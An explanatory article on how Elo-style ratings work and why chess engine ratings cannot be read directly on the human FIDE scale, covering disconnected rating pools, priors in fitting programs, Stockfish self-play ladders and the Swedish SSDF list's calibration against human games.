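# Comparing AI ratings with human ratings when the two sides rarely play each other

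## What a rating says and what it leaves open

A rating is a number fitted to results so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they score against each other. The best-known rating system is named after Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master who designed it for the United States Chess Federation around 1960. FIDE, the international chess federation, adopted it in 1970, and other games, programming contests and public comparisons of language models have since used the same idea. People and machines therefore both have ratings, often similar-looking four-digit numbers, and people commonly compare them directly to judge how far a machine is above or below a human expert.

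Published chess ratings give at least three figures for how far the best chess program, or engine, is ahead of Magnus Carlsen. Carlsen led the FIDE list of December 2026 with 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Engines have separate lists, which volunteers compute from games between engines. One volunteer group runs the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL). Its September update, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, posted by Banks (2026), has the engine Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, which puts it 1289 or 1025 points above Carlsen. Both lists are for variants of chess that shuffle the starting position of the pieces. For ordinary chess, the blitz list that CCRL (2026) computed in May had an older version, Stockfish 17.1, at 3792, a lead of 988 points. To choose among these figures, or to reject all three, one has to know what a rating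 point is.

### From a difference to an expected score

If player A has the rating Ra and player B the rating Rb, the Elo formula gives A's expected score per game as

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

A win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. With a lead of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, and 10 to that power is about 0.316, so E = 1/1.316, or 76 percent. With a lead of 400 points, the exponent is −1 and E = 1/1.1, or 91 percent. The number 400 is a convention that makes a 400-point lead equal to odds of 10 to 1.

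The same formula has an older form, the Bradley–Terry model, in which every player has a single positive strength and the odds of winning are the ratio of two strengths. Write A's strength as sa = 10^(Ra/400), and B's likewise, and the expected score becomes

E = sa / (sa + sb)

A player with twice the strength of another is rated about 120 points higher. In this model, adding rating differences multiplies the odds, so if A is a 10-to-1 favorite over B, and B is a 10-to-1 favorite over C, then A must be a 100-to-1 favorite over C, with a lead of 800 points.

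Taken literally, a lead of 1289 points means that Carlsen would take one point from Stockfish in about 1,670 games, and a lead of 1025 means one point in about 366. No match has ever produced such a figure. On the list where it is rated 4093, Stockfish 18 scored 57.6 percent over 5,897 games against opponents rated 45 points lower on average. That is good evidence of how it compares with engines of similar strength. But a gap of a thousand points on such a list is the sum of many smaller gaps between engines, and none of the games behind the list involved a human.

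FIDE uses a printed table instead of the formula. The table is based on Elo's assumption that a player's form varies from game to game along a normal curve, and an old FIDE handbook page, *Some comments on the Rating system*, calls the formula a "close approximation" to it. This is true for moderate rating differences. The table in the current regulations (FIDE, 2023) gives the stronger player an expected score of .76 at a difference of 200 points and .92 at 400. Above 735 points it gives the stronger player 1.0, while the formula still gives the weaker player more than 1 percent. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* shows the effect on a grandmaster rated 2650 who plays someone rated 1900. The grandmaster gains nothing from a win and loses 5 points for a draw and 10 for a defeat.

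For most players, FIDE counts any rating difference above 400 points as exactly 400, so the far end of its table of expected scores is never used. Since October 2025, FIDE has exempted players rated 2650 and above, about 70 people, from this cap. A lead of a thousand points therefore has three possible readings on the human scale: odds of several hundred to one by the formula, certainty by the table, and an expected score of .92 under the cap. Humans seldom play across such large gaps, so the choice matters mainly for engines.

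The formula predicts only the score, so 76 points from 100 games means a 200-point lead whether the player won 76 and lost 24 or won 52, drew 48 and lost none. Bayeselo, which CCRL uses to compute its lists, has a separate term for draws and treats these two results differently. In the forum thread *BayesianElo or Ordo ?*, a poster entered a 76 percent score with 48 percent draws and got a gap of about 160 points. Increasing the number of games from 1,000 to 10,000 narrowed the margin of error but did not change the gap. A draw rate that high is realistic, since 45.9 percent of the games on CCRL's blitz list ended in draws.

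### Why a list has no zero of its own

The formula uses only the difference Rb − Ra, so adding the same constant to every rating on a list changes none of the predictions. In the Bradley–Terry form, adding the constant multiplies every strength by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

A pool is a group of players whose ratings come from results among themselves. Those results can determine the rating differences between members, but not the overall level of the ratings. If we subtract 1289 points from every engine on the list that has Stockfish 18 at 4093, Stockfish is level with Carlsen at 2804, but it still leads the engine Dragon 3.3 by 95 points, and the new list fits the games exactly as well as the old one. The level has to come from an anchor, which is a player's rating or another value that somebody fixes by decision instead of calculating it from the games.

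CCRL's two lists for shuffled chess show the effect nicely. Sixteen engines appear on both in the same version. Fifteen of them stand between 264 and 286 points higher on one list than on the other, and Stockfish leads Dragon 3.3 by 95 points on both. The lists largely agree about who is better than whom and by how much; what separates them is mostly a constant. (Halogen 16 is the exception, with a difference of only 187, and no constant will repair that.)

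Rating differences within a single pool are still meaningful. When the Stockfish project (2026) released version 19 of its engine in September, it announced a gain of up to 44 points over version 18. By the rating formula, a 44-point gain means an expected score of about 56 percent against the older version, regardless of where the scale's zero point is set.

Rating authorities can also change a scale in ways that alter the gaps between players. In March 2024 FIDE raised every rating below 2000 by 40 percent of its distance from 2000 to counter a long deflation, ChessBase reported. A player at 1500 went to 1700 and a player at 1900 to 1940. The gap between the two shrank from 400 points to 240, and the stronger player's expected score fell from 91 percent to 80, without a game between them. The change affected about 350,000 players, according to TarjeiJS's *FIDE Adjusts Ratings For 350,000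 Players In Major Change*. FIDE describes the rating scale in its regulations as "an arbitrary one". Because the scale can change, saying that a machine had "a 1700 rating" in human terms is ambiguous without the year.

### Updating and fitting

Human federations revise ratings as results come in. After each game, a player's rating moves by

K × (S − E)

where S is the actual score, E the expected one, and K a factor that sets how fast ratings react. FIDE uses K = 40 for newcomers and most juniors, 20 for players who have never reached 2400, and 10 for those who have. It adds up the changes and publishes a new list every month. Carlsen lost almost 20 points at a single event in Budapest before the December list; at K = 10, this means that he scored about two points less than his rating predicted. Old results fade out as new ones arrive. The old handbook page puts the turnover at roughly 75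 games for K = 10.

Under this method, the pool's overall level carries over from earlier ratings. Each month's list starts from the previous month's, and newcomers' first ratings are based on the opponents they happened to play and two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800.

The volunteers who run engine lists instead collect all the games played for a list and search for the one set of ratings that makes the results most probable. The order of the games does not affect the ratings. In the plain Bradley–Terry model, each player's expected scores over all games must add up to the points the player actually scored. CCRL (2026) computed a list for shuffled chess in February from 808,907 games by 562 programs.

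Fitting ratings to all games at once assumes that each player's strength is constant. This is reasonable for engines, because a given version on given hardware is as strong this year as it was last year. People improve and decline, so the same procedure would average a champion's games with those the same person played as a beginner. A commenter with a computer chess background, writing under the Lichess post *Exact Ratings for Everyone on Lichess*, argues that the assumption is false for humans but usually close enough, and would rather fit all their games at once too. That may well be right for a few months of play, but it seems hard to defend for a whole career.

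Because the ratings are fitted simultaneously, new games between other engines can move the rating of an engine that has not changed. Stockfish 18 was rated 4103 in February and 4093 in September on the same list, though the program had not changed. The margins of error were 12 and 9 points, so the drop may be noise.

A performance rating, the third kind of number, is the rating at which a player's result in one event would have been exactly as expected. FIDE computes it by taking the opponents' average rating and adding the difference that its table assigns to the percentage score. In late 2025 Polina Shuvalova scored 9.5 out of 10 at the Women's World Team Championship, for a performance of 2827, as FIDE (2025) reported. The table assigns 470 points to a 95 percent score, so her opponents must have averaged about 2357. The formula would assign 511 points, for a performance of nearly 2870.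 Her official rating rose by 30 points, to 2502. Ten games against opponents at that level are weak evidence of how she would do against players rated 2800, and a lucky week affects a performance rating in full. A player who wins every game has no finite performance rating, so FIDE "notionally" adds 800 points. These limits matter for AI systems because their human-scale ratings often come from a handful of events.

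### The scales in use

Several rating scales come up again below, and they differ in who competes and in how the numbers arise.

- FIDE rates people in over-the-board tournament chess, by monthly updating.
- Lichess, a free chess server, rates its users with Glicko-2, a successor to Elo's system that also tracks how erratic each player's results are. Everyone starts at 1500. The site's help page, Lichess' *Chess rating systems*, warns that its ratings compare players only within its own pool.
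- CCRL, founded in 2005, and the older Swedish list SSDF, which began in the 1980s with dedicated chess computers, rate engines, as Chess Programming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists* records. The first engine above 3600 on the SSDF list was Lc0, at 3610, in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023).
- Goratings is a website that rates professional Go players from their game records.
- Codeforces is a site for programming contests. Contestants there do not play each other; the site works out ratings from the order in which they finish.
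- Arena leaderboards rate AI models. Users see two answers to the same request and vote for the better one, and each vote counts as a game between the two models.

### What has to hold before a number can move

A rating from an engine list can be read on FIDE's scale only if the two lists share a zero point or the offset between them is known. The offset is the constant by which one pool's ratings are too high relative to the other's. CCRL's own lists differ by about 275 points, so each engine list would need its own offset to human ratings.

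A given difference in skill must also be worth the same number of points in both pools. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on chess engines for decades, gives an example of two lists where this fails in the thread *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, which compares the engine rating lists CCRL and CEGT. The two lists roughly agree for engines near 3500, but for engines about as good as strong amateurs, in the range of 2100 to 2400, CCRL's ratings are higher by perhaps 200 to 250 points. Kaufman attributes this to the different programs that compute the lists. Adding a constant to one list to make them agree at 2200 would make them disagree at 3500.

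Finally, a player's strength must not depend on the opponent, because the formula uses the same number for a player against everybody. Suppose an engine scored 76 percent against one human rated 2600 and 50 percent against another human rated 2600, over enough games to rule out luck. Its rating would be 2800 based on the first set of results and 2600 based on the second, and any single rating would be an average that shifts with the choice of opponents. Engines earn their ratings against other engines, so if an engine does relatively better or worse against people, its rating will be misleading even when the zero and the spread are exactly right.

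## When two groups of players never meet

Suppose Ana and Ben are chess players and X and Y are engines. Ana wins 76 of 100 games against Ben, X wins 91 of 100 against Y, and none of the games are drawn. No human ever plays an engine. By the Elo formula, Ana is rated 200 points above Ben, and X is rated 400 points above Y. Anchoring Ana at 2600 puts Ben at 2400 but does not determine either engine's rating.

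The probability of all the results together is a product with one factor for each game, and each factor depends on one rating difference. In this example every difference is between two humans or between two engines, so adding an offset to both engines and to neither human leaves every factor as it was. Here are three of the infinitely many lists that fit the 200 games equally well:

| Ana | Ben | X | Y | Ana's expected score against X |
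|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 2400 | 1800 | 1400 | 99 percent |
| 2600 | 2400 | 2800 | 2400 | 24 percent |
| 2600 | 2400 | 3800 | 3400 | 0.1 percent |

No number of further games inside the two pools would narrow this range. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) state the general rule in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that the graph of who has played whom must be connected before anyone can rank all the players together. The same holds within a human pool. Boak (2006) points out in *Comparing Rating Lists* that two amateurs could play each other 1,000 times and learn the gap between them, but still have no idea how either would do against everybody else.

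Leaderboards of language models can have this problem when a site retires old models before new ones have faced them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, simulated the effect. The fitted ranking closely matched the simulated models' true skill when they had met in many different pairings, but it put four models in the wrong places when the pairings were sparse.

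### Ford's condition

If Ana now plays X ten times and loses every game, the pools are connected, but the offset still has no best value. If X is rated 400 points above Ana, the probability of X winning all ten games is 39 percent. It rises to 91 percent at 800 points and 99 percent at 1200. A larger gap always fits the results slightly better, so the fitting procedure keeps raising the engines' ratings without limit.

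In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford gave the exact condition under which the Bradley–Terry model has one finite set of best-fitting ratings, once an anchor has fixed the zero. However the players are divided into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other at least once (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022, *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*). An equivalent condition is easier to check: a chain of wins, in which A beat B, B beat C, and so on, must lead from every player to every other. If the condition fails, no such set of ratings exists. Ernst Zermelo had already proved this in 1929, according to *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021).

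Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, worked out what happens to each pair of players when the condition fails. If chains of wins run both ways between two players, the gap between their ratings is finite. If chains run only one way, the fitted chance that the player at the winning end beats the other is exactly 1. If there is no chain in either direction, any chance from 0 to 1 fits equally well. Ana and X had no chain at first and have a one-way chain after the ten losses. Wu and colleagues think it more reasonable in both situations to analyze the two groups separately, which would leave humans and engines without a common rating list.

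A single win or draw by the weaker side fixes the problem, at least formally. Suppose Ben draws one game with Y. If a draw counts as half a win and half a loss, there is a chain from the humans to the engines, and all the ratings become finite. With the gaps inside each pool held fixed, the best fit puts X about 558 points above Ana. If Ben had won that game, X would be only 427 points above Ana. Half a point in one game therefore moves every engine by about 130 points relative to every human, and the 200 games inside the pools don't reduce this sensitivity.

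### What a prior adds

Rating programs seldom output infinite values because most use a prior, an assumption about the ratings that the programmer makes before looking at any results. Here, the prior usually amounts to adding some imaginary games.

Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, gives the example of a player who wins five games out of five. The plain model gives an infinite rating gap, which summarizes the results correctly but is a poor forecast, since the loser might well win the sixth game. One remedy is to credit each player with a small number δ of extra wins over the other. One can choose δ by asking how likely a player who has won the only game so far should seem to win the next. The same five wins give a gap of 311 points if the answer is 67 percent (δ = 1), 417 points if it is 75 percent (δ = 0.5), and 1,076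 points if it is 99 percent (δ = 1/98).

Another remedy gives each player one win and one loss against an imaginary opponent of average strength. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) shows that this is the same as a standard bell-shaped prior on the ratings. The method produces an offset even between pools that have never met. It places each pool where its members together would score 50 percent against the imaginary player, so both pools have the same middle. For the four players of the example, before any human had met an engine, it would rate X about 100 points above Ana. That figure follows from the assumption that the average human and the average engine are equally strong, and contains no information about how humans compare with engines.

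Bayeselo, the program behind CCRL's engine lists, distributes its imaginary games differently. Its prior pulls ratings together. *Bayesian Elo Rating*, the page by the program's author, Coulom, gives a gap of 82 points after a single win and 338 after ten straight wins. In an August 2008 forum thread, *more on engine testing*, Coulom explained that the program adds imaginary draws only between players who have actually met. For each real game it adds 1/N1 + 1/N2 of a draw, where N1 and N2 are the total numbers of games the two players have played. Pools with no games between them therefore get no imaginary draws between them, and any offset printed for them would have to come from the way the program starts and centers its search.

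In the same thread, Coulom tested a pool with one-way results. He generated two groups of 100 players, with every game inside a group decided by a coin flip. Each player also played one game against a player from the other group, and the same group won all 100 of these games. Bayeselo rated the winning group at about +420 on average and the losing group at about −420, a gap of roughly 840 points.

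Coulom's rule adds a total of one or two imaginary draws to the 100 games between the groups. (His explanation gets two by assuming 99 games per player, but his printed list has 199 per player, which would give one.) Without these draws the gap would be infinite. In the plain Bradley–Terry model, 100 wins and one imaginary draw give a gap of 921 points, and 100 wins and a tenth of a draw give 1,320. Weakening the prior tenfold therefore adds about 400 points, so the gap depends as much on the programmer's choice of prior as on the 100 games. CCRL has tried other settings. In Kaufman's thread *CCRL question re bayeselo*, Banks lists one with a prior of 0.1, compared with 2 in Coulom's examples, but says that the lists use the default values.

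The printed margins of error can also be too small, because the default calculation treats the opponents' ratings as exactly known. In Coulom's test, it gave the top player's rating a margin of 47 points. When Coulom switched to a slower calculation that also counts the uncertainty of the link between the groups, the margin grew to 154. He added that after a result of 100 percent the true interval should be strongly lopsided, which neither figure shows.

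A prior can also shrink a gap that the results support well. H. G. Muller, another poster in the thread, imagined engines A and B that each play the same 1,000 opponents once. A scores 990 points and B scores 10. If the opponents are about equally strong, A's rating is 798 above theirs and B's is 798 below, a gap of nearly 1,600. But each opponent has played only two real games, so the imaginary draws have a large effect, and Muller calculated that Bayeselo would report a gap of about 400. Coulom agreed that the prior was wrong in this case. The example is hypothetical, but results from a crowd of people who each play a machine once or twice would look much like it.

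### How much a one-sided match can show

Without a prior, how precisely does a match determine a gap? Suppose the stronger player has a chance p of winning each game, and there are no draws. Over n games, the share of wins has a standard error of

sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

The Elo formula, solved for the rating gap D, is

D = 400 × log10(p/(1 − p)) = 173.7 × ln(p/(1 − p))

since 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10 is 173.7. A small change in p changes D by 173.7/(p(1 − p)) times as much. Multiplying this by the standard error of the share of wins gives the standard error of the gap:

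SE(D) = 173.7 / sqrt(n p(1 − p))

For 100 games between equals, p is 0.5 and the standard error is about 35 points. If the stronger side wins 99 percent of the time, the standard error for 100 games is about 175 points, and the pair would have to play about 2,500 games to reduce it to 35. The factor p(1 − p) also appears in the formula that Wu and colleagues give for a complete list, where it determines how much each game adds to the precision of the ratings, so a game whose result is nearly certain adds almost nothing.

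At p = 0.99 even the 175 points are optimistic, because the estimate depends on very few upsets. One loss in 100 games implies a lead of 798 points, two losses 676 and three losses 604. In more than a third of such matches the stronger side would win all 100 games, leaving no finite estimate.

Measuring the gap takes even more games at the rating differences that engine lists suggest. If an engine were 1,000 points above the best human on the human scale, the two would have to play about 3,800 games to measure that lead with a standard error of 50 points. At one game a day, this would take more than ten years, and the human would score about twelve points from wins and draws.

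Draws help a little. They make results vary less, so if a share d of the games ends in draws, the formula becomes

SE(D) = 173.7 × sqrt(p(1 − p) − d/4) / (sqrt(n) × p(1 − p))

where p is now the expected score. For two closely matched engines that draw three quarters of their games, this cuts the error in half. At p = 0.99 the correction can't do much, because at most 2 percent of the games can be draws.

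Uneven matches are better than close ones for measuring how far a scale is stretched. The precision of that measurement depends on the error as a fraction of the rating gap, which is smallest when the gap is about 417 points and the stronger side scores 92 percent. Muller gives a similar rule of thumb in *EloStat, Bayeselo and Ordo*, that games between engines about 400 points apart are the most informative about overall scaling. He notes that testers mostly pair engines of nearly equal strength.

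A clean sweep needs separate treatment, since the formula for the standard error breaks down when nobody has lost. It still gives a lower bound. Find the chance p at which n straight wins would happen only 5 percent of the time:

p^n = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

A smaller p would make the sweep even less likely, so the rating lead that corresponds to this p is the smallest lead the sweep supports with 95 percent confidence. For 60 wins, p is 0.951, which means odds of 19.5 to 1 and a lead of 516 points.

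| Straight wins | Smallest lead supported at 95 percent |
|---|---|
| 5 | 34 |
| 10 | 183 |
| 60 | 516 |
| 100 | 607 |
| 1,000 | 1,009 |

A clean sweep sets no upper bound on the lead, because a larger lead only makes a sweep more likely. The lower bound rises slowly, by roughly 120 points each time the number of wins doubles. Stockfish 18 would need about 5,000 straight wins against Carlsen to support the largest of its apparent leads over him, 1,289 points. These calculations assume that the games are independent and that neither side's strength changes, which is doubtful for a person who keeps losing to the same machine.

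In the 2008 thread, Muller argued that 100 wins to none put the losing group at least about 1,000 points behind. Uri Blass, another engine programmer, thought the difference could be 1,000 points or 2,000, and that one could only be sure it was very big. By the calculation above, the 100 games support a lead of at least 607 points. Blass was right that the result sets no upper limit, but Muller's minimum was too high, and the 840 points that Bayeselo printed is one of many values that fit. For the same reason, Boak advised against rating amateurs by their games against grandmasters. Even 1,000 such games would show that the amateurs are far weaker but leave their place among other amateurs almost as uncertain as before.

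### Stockfish against itself

If direct games are too one-sided, testers can try to connect players far apart in strength through a ladder of intermediate players, each close enough to the next for an informative match. Engine lists are built largely this way. An experiment by John Kominek, a hobbyist engine tester, shows how a ladder can fail even when every step has plenty of games. He ran it on New Year's Day 2023 and described it, partly from memory, in *Real engine ELO* (2026), a forum thread started by De Billoëz.

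Kominek varied each engine's strength by repeatedly doubling the number of positions, or nodes, it could examine per move. He anchored the ratings to the CCRL rating of an engine called Gaviota. Up to 2^18 nodes, about 262,000, all engine settings within roughly 1,000 points of each other played each other. Above that, each version of Stockfish played only against itself at other node counts. Stockfish 15 with 2^22 nodes, for example, played Stockfish 15 with 2^18 to 2^21 nodes and with 2^23 and 2^24. At the maximum of 2^29 nodes, about 537 million, a setting might be connected to the rest by just one match of 648 games.

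The results met Ford's condition, since every setting won some games and lost or drew others, so the fit produced a finite rating for each setting. At the top of the ladders, the ratings of Stockfish 10 and 11 had passed 4000 and showed no sign of leveling off, while those of the newer versions, 12 to 15.1, leveled off near 3600. Stockfish 10 was also rated above Stockfish 11.

Kominek later tested part of this order directly and found that the ladders had ranked Stockfish 10 and Stockfish 11 in the wrong order. Stockfish 11 played 648 games against Stockfish 10, with 2^29 nodes each, and won 123, drew 475 and lost 50. It scored 55.6 percent, which is a lead of 39 points, with a standard error of about 7 after accounting for the draws.

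Kominek did not play what would have been the most striking match, between Stockfish 10 and Stockfish 15.1. Stockfish 10 is rated some 400 points higher, which implies that it would score about 91 percent. Kominek expected it to "get walloped" instead, which is very plausible given how many releases lie between the two.

Luck cannot explain the discrepancy. Even if each of the eleven doublings from 2^18 to 2^29 had rested on a single match of 648 games, the random error over a whole ladder would have been about 45 points, and the many draws would have made it smaller. More likely, the rating gap between a version and a weaker copy of itself depends on the version. Versions up to 11 judged positions by hand-written rules, and versions from 12 on used a small neural network. In Kominek's analysis, the newer versions could always hold a draw from some of the 324 starting positions he used, even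 against a copy of themselves with far more nodes. Such draws limit the rating gap. If half of all games were certain draws, the stronger copy could never score above 75 percent, so its lead could never exceed 191 points per match. Weaker copies of the older versions kept making mistakes that stronger copies could exploit, so the rating gaps on their ladders were larger.

Some of his later figures suggest the same thing. Stockfish 11 with 2^29 nodes scored 56.4 percent against itself with 2^28, which on its own implies a gap of 45 points. On a list that also included games against other opponents, the two settings were only 15 points apart. If every doubling had exaggerated the gap by 30 points, eleven doublings would have added more than 300 points, though the exaggeration probably varied from one doubling to the next.

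Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* that when a single path of games joins two players, as on a ladder, the fitted gap between them is the sum of the gaps along that path. They also prove that if the true leads do not add up in this way, the ratings depend on who plays whom, even after unlimited games. Above 2^18 nodes, the only path from Stockfish 10 to Stockfish 11 led down one ladder to the shared games and up the other, so any exaggeration in the gaps along that path directly affected the comparison.

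Kominek concluded that there should be as many games as possible between different versions at every level. Otherwise, systematic errors can be much larger than the printed error margins. A ladder that starts with games between human masters and 1980s chess computers, then reaches today's engines through engine games alone, has the same structure as his but many more steps.

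## How a machine list gets its zero point

Members of SSDF, the Swedish association that tested chess computers from 1984 to 2023, built a ladder of this kind. They played a few hundred games between people and early machines, and the higher ratings all came from games between computers. Few engine lists are based on even that much human data. How much we can learn about people from a list depends on its anchor, and list makers have chosen very different anchors.

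### What the zero can rest on

The simplest anchor is an arbitrary number. For a small engine tournament in the forum thread *UCI_Elo*, the tester fixed a weak program, NSVChess, at 1500, although its CCRL rating was 946. Using 946 instead would have lowered every rating in the tournament by 554 points without changing any predictions.

Many testers borrow a value from another list, as Kominek did when he anchored his Stockfish ladders to Gaviota's CCRL rating. A borrowed anchor can't contain more information about people than its source list, and its value depends on which list the tester picks. Stockfish 17.1 is rated almost 3800 on CCRL's blitz list and about 3600 on the slower one. In the thread started by De Billoëz, Kominek describes these lists as two unconnected pools, each internally sound.

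A list maker can also assign a value to a program based on how it plays. chessbenchllm, a public leaderboard that rates language models at chess, gives a rating of 400 to a program that picks its moves at random, because 400 is the lowest rating Lichess allows. This rating doesn't measure the program's strength. In a discussion among Stockfish users, *Why is UCI_Elo's min 1350?*, one commenter put a random mover at 1200, which is hard to believe but shows how widely such guesses vary.

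In a few games, though not in chess, a perfect player is available to serve as the anchor. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones used games between the networks to rate them relative to each other, then matched the best ones against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and fixed MoHex's rating at zero. A network rated −50 is therefore almost perfect, regardless of which other players are in the pool. To place people on this scale, someone would still have to play Hex against the networks.

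That leaves games against rated humans, the only anchor that ties a machine list to a human scale directly. SSDF is the best-documented case.

### The Swedish list and its human games

SSDF's members tested chess computers at home, at tournament speed, usually in 20-game matches between two machines. SSDF explained in an FAQ from about 1995 that games among computers alone give "a relative rating that is just valid among those computers". So SSDF also had computers play several hundred games against people in serious tournaments, and used the results to set the level of the whole list. It claimed that a computer that played enough games against Swedes would end up with a rating close to its listed one.

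The scale was Sweden's national one. A note for American readers in the 1995 text put US ratings about 150 points above Swedish ones. In a later version, which a forum user copied in December 1999, the same sentence gave 50 points. According to both versions, the gap was perhaps larger below 2000 and smaller above. A machine rated 2400 on the Swedish scale would therefore be rated about 2550 on the US scale by the 1995 version and about 2450 by the later one. That difference came entirely from the estimates of the gap between Swedish and American players' ratings.

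SSDF kept finding that its level was too high. Chessprogramming Wiki lists the corrections, citing the association's own history:

| Year | Change to every rating on the list |
|---|---|
| 1985 | −49, then −23 |
| 1986 | −17 to −22 |
| 1987 | about −3 |
| 1988 | about −18 |
| 1989 | about −70 |
| 2000 | −100 |

The cuts of the 1980s total 180 to 185 points. Thoralf Karlsson, SSDF's chairman, later gave part of the reason. The association believed people were learning to exploit the programs' weaknesses, so at some points it discarded the older games against humans.

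From the summer of 1991, the level stayed the same for nine years. It was based on 337 tournament games that computers had played against Swedes between 1987 and 1991, according to a statement by Karlsson reprinted in full in Sonas (2003), *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*. By early 1995, the list covered 41,088 games. A sample of 337 games is respectable, since it would fix the level with a standard error of about 19 points if the players were equal and there were no draws. Its weakness was that it covered only the machines and people of around 1990.

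Karlsson regretted that SSDF had been unable to play more such games "for many years". The programs had become too good. SSDF considered matches between players more than 400 points apart meaningless, so a program near 2600 needed opponents above 2200, and there are few of those. Money was also a problem. Graham Laight, a computer chess enthusiast, estimated in 1999 that another event like the Aegon tournament, a yearly Dutch competition between people and computers, would cost about $120,000. He doubted that anyone would sponsor it, because IBM had already used up much of the publicity available from human–computer chess.

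### The dispute over Chess Tiger

In December 1999 the program Chess Tiger was rated 2696 on the SSDF list, and only 11 people in the world had a higher FIDE rating. Laight asked a computer chess forum whether the program's rating could be correct. His follow-up, *Re: Chess Tiger - Is It Really 2696 ELO?* (Laight, 1999), records the resulting argument.

Fernando Villegas answered that computer ratings were valid among computers, but that nobody had a method for relating them to human ratings, "only guesses". He added that monkeys would have ratings too if they played chess. Laight objected that a monkey's rating would be very low, perhaps 100. Robert Hyatt, a computer scientist and chess programmer, corrected him, saying that some monkeys could easily be rated above 2800 if they played only other monkeys. Hyatt considered SSDF ratings perfectly valid but said that, apart from both having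 four digits, they had nothing to do with FIDE ratings.

Laight replied that SSDF's computers had also played humans. He quoted the association's account of those games and its remark that the list agreed fairly well with results from the Aegon tournament.

Hyatt was right about the monkeys, but "nothing" was too strong for a list that drew on 337 games against humans. Laight could point to a real link with human ratings, but it was a link to machines of 1991, and Chess Tiger was connected to those machines only through eight years of games between computers. The reassuring sentence about Aegon was also old, since it had already appeared in the 1995 text. Neither side had a decent number of recent games between strong programs and rated people. Hyatt mentioned that one programmer was playing such games with his program Rebel, and expected them to give "some vague notion" of its FIDE strength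 after another year or so.

### The cut of 2000

SSDF adjusted its list without waiting for Rebel. In August 2000, Karlsson announced that the best programs on the latest hardware were clearly not achieving their list ratings against humans. From Chris Carson's compilation of recent tournament games between computers and people with Elo ratings, the association calculated that its ratings were about 100 points too high, and lowered them all by 100. Chess Tiger's 2696 would have become 2596.

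According to Sonas, the cut was based on about 100 games from 1997 to 2000. The human players had an average FIDE rating below 2400, and only two of the events included very strong players. Karlsson also had to guess how much the hardware at these events differed from SSDF's own.

A hundred games leave a standard error of about 35 points, so a correction of 100 points was compatible with anything from roughly 30 to 170. Combining this error with that of the older 337 games gives a standard error of about 40 points for the disagreement between the two calibrations, which makes luck alone an unlikely explanation for a disagreement of 100. Karlsson named three possible explanations but did not know which was right: a difference between Swedish and FIDE ratings, people learning to play against computers, and a "spreading effect" in lists computed from computer games. The first would mean that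 part of the 100 points had nothing to do with machines, because the cut also moved the list from the Swedish rating scale to the FIDE scale.

The cut preserved the order of the programs and the gaps between them. It also applied to the old machines, whose level had come from their own games against people. In the forum post *Dedicated Chess Machine Elo vs Human Elo, a least squares analysis*, JayRod compares the SSDF ratings of some of these machines with the ratings they achieved against humans between 1987 and 1991. Over the 14 entries, the rating from human games is higher by 92 points on average. Single entries range from 94 points lower to 219 higher, which is unsurprising because most rest on 15 to 28 games. The average is about what one would expect if JayRod's SSDF ratings date from after 2000, because a correction that suited the newest programs would have made the oldest ones 100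 points too low. Three months before the cut, Tomic (2000) had objected in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate* that a constant could not repair a list that was too high at the top and too low at the bottom.

By 2003 Sonas believed that the level of the SSDF list had drifted upward again. The top of the list had risen by about 200 points in the three years since the cut, but he calculated that the top computers' performance rating against people had risen by only 62 points between 1998–2000 and 2001–2003. He thought it a mistake to conclude from SSDF ratings above 2800 that the programs would dominate top grandmasters, because more than 80 percent of the humans used to set the new level were rated below 2550.

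*The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* covers 162,991 games by 435 computers. The wiki's table shows no correction after 2000. If there was none, the list's level still came from about 100 games that people had played before the autumn of 2000.

### Engine strength settings as anchors

People who want a human-looking rating for a new chess program today usually have it play an established engine weakened to a chosen strength, which is far easier than organizing a tournament.

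Stockfish's UCI_Elo option lets a user choose any rating from 1320 to 3190. The program converts the number into an internal skill level. At lower levels, it is more likely to play a weaker move instead of the best one it has found. According to Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, the developers calibrated the setting in games with two minutes per side plus one second per move, and anchored it to CCRL 40/4, a rating list for engines playing fast games. Because the scale comes from an engine list, a setting of 1500 may not match the strength of an ordinary club player.

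The developer Joost VandeVondele did the first calibration in July 2019, and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019) preserves his notes. He ran a tournament between 17 strength settings of Stockfish and two weak engines, goldfish and sungorus. He fixed goldfish at 2000, roughly its CCRL rating, and computed the other ratings from the games. The settings' ratings were close to their nominal values, for example 2104 for the 2106 setting and 1738 for the 1740 setting.

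The scale was therefore consistent with itself, but VandeVondele warned that its connection to CCRL was "a bit weak". Sungorus was about 300 points ahead of goldfish on CCRL, but only 205 ahead in this tournament. Using sungorus as the anchor, at its CCRL rating, would have raised every strength setting by almost 100 points. No human took part at any stage. Even the minimum rating isn't based on human play. It is the rating that the weakest skill level happened to achieve, according to a reply in *Why is UCI_Elo's min 1350?*.

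Other engines offer the same option but calibrate it differently or not at all. In the tournament where NSVChess's rating was fixed at 1500, six of the engines were set to play at 1500. Their measured ratings ran from 1278 to 2020, a range of 742 points. The arbitrary anchor doesn't affect this range, and the margins of error, 110 to 156 points each, are much too small to explain it. One of the six, CT800, was rated 1759. Its programmer, Althoff, writes in *UCI_Elo* that its scale "isn't really calibrated to anything" and was meant to let weaker players have fun.

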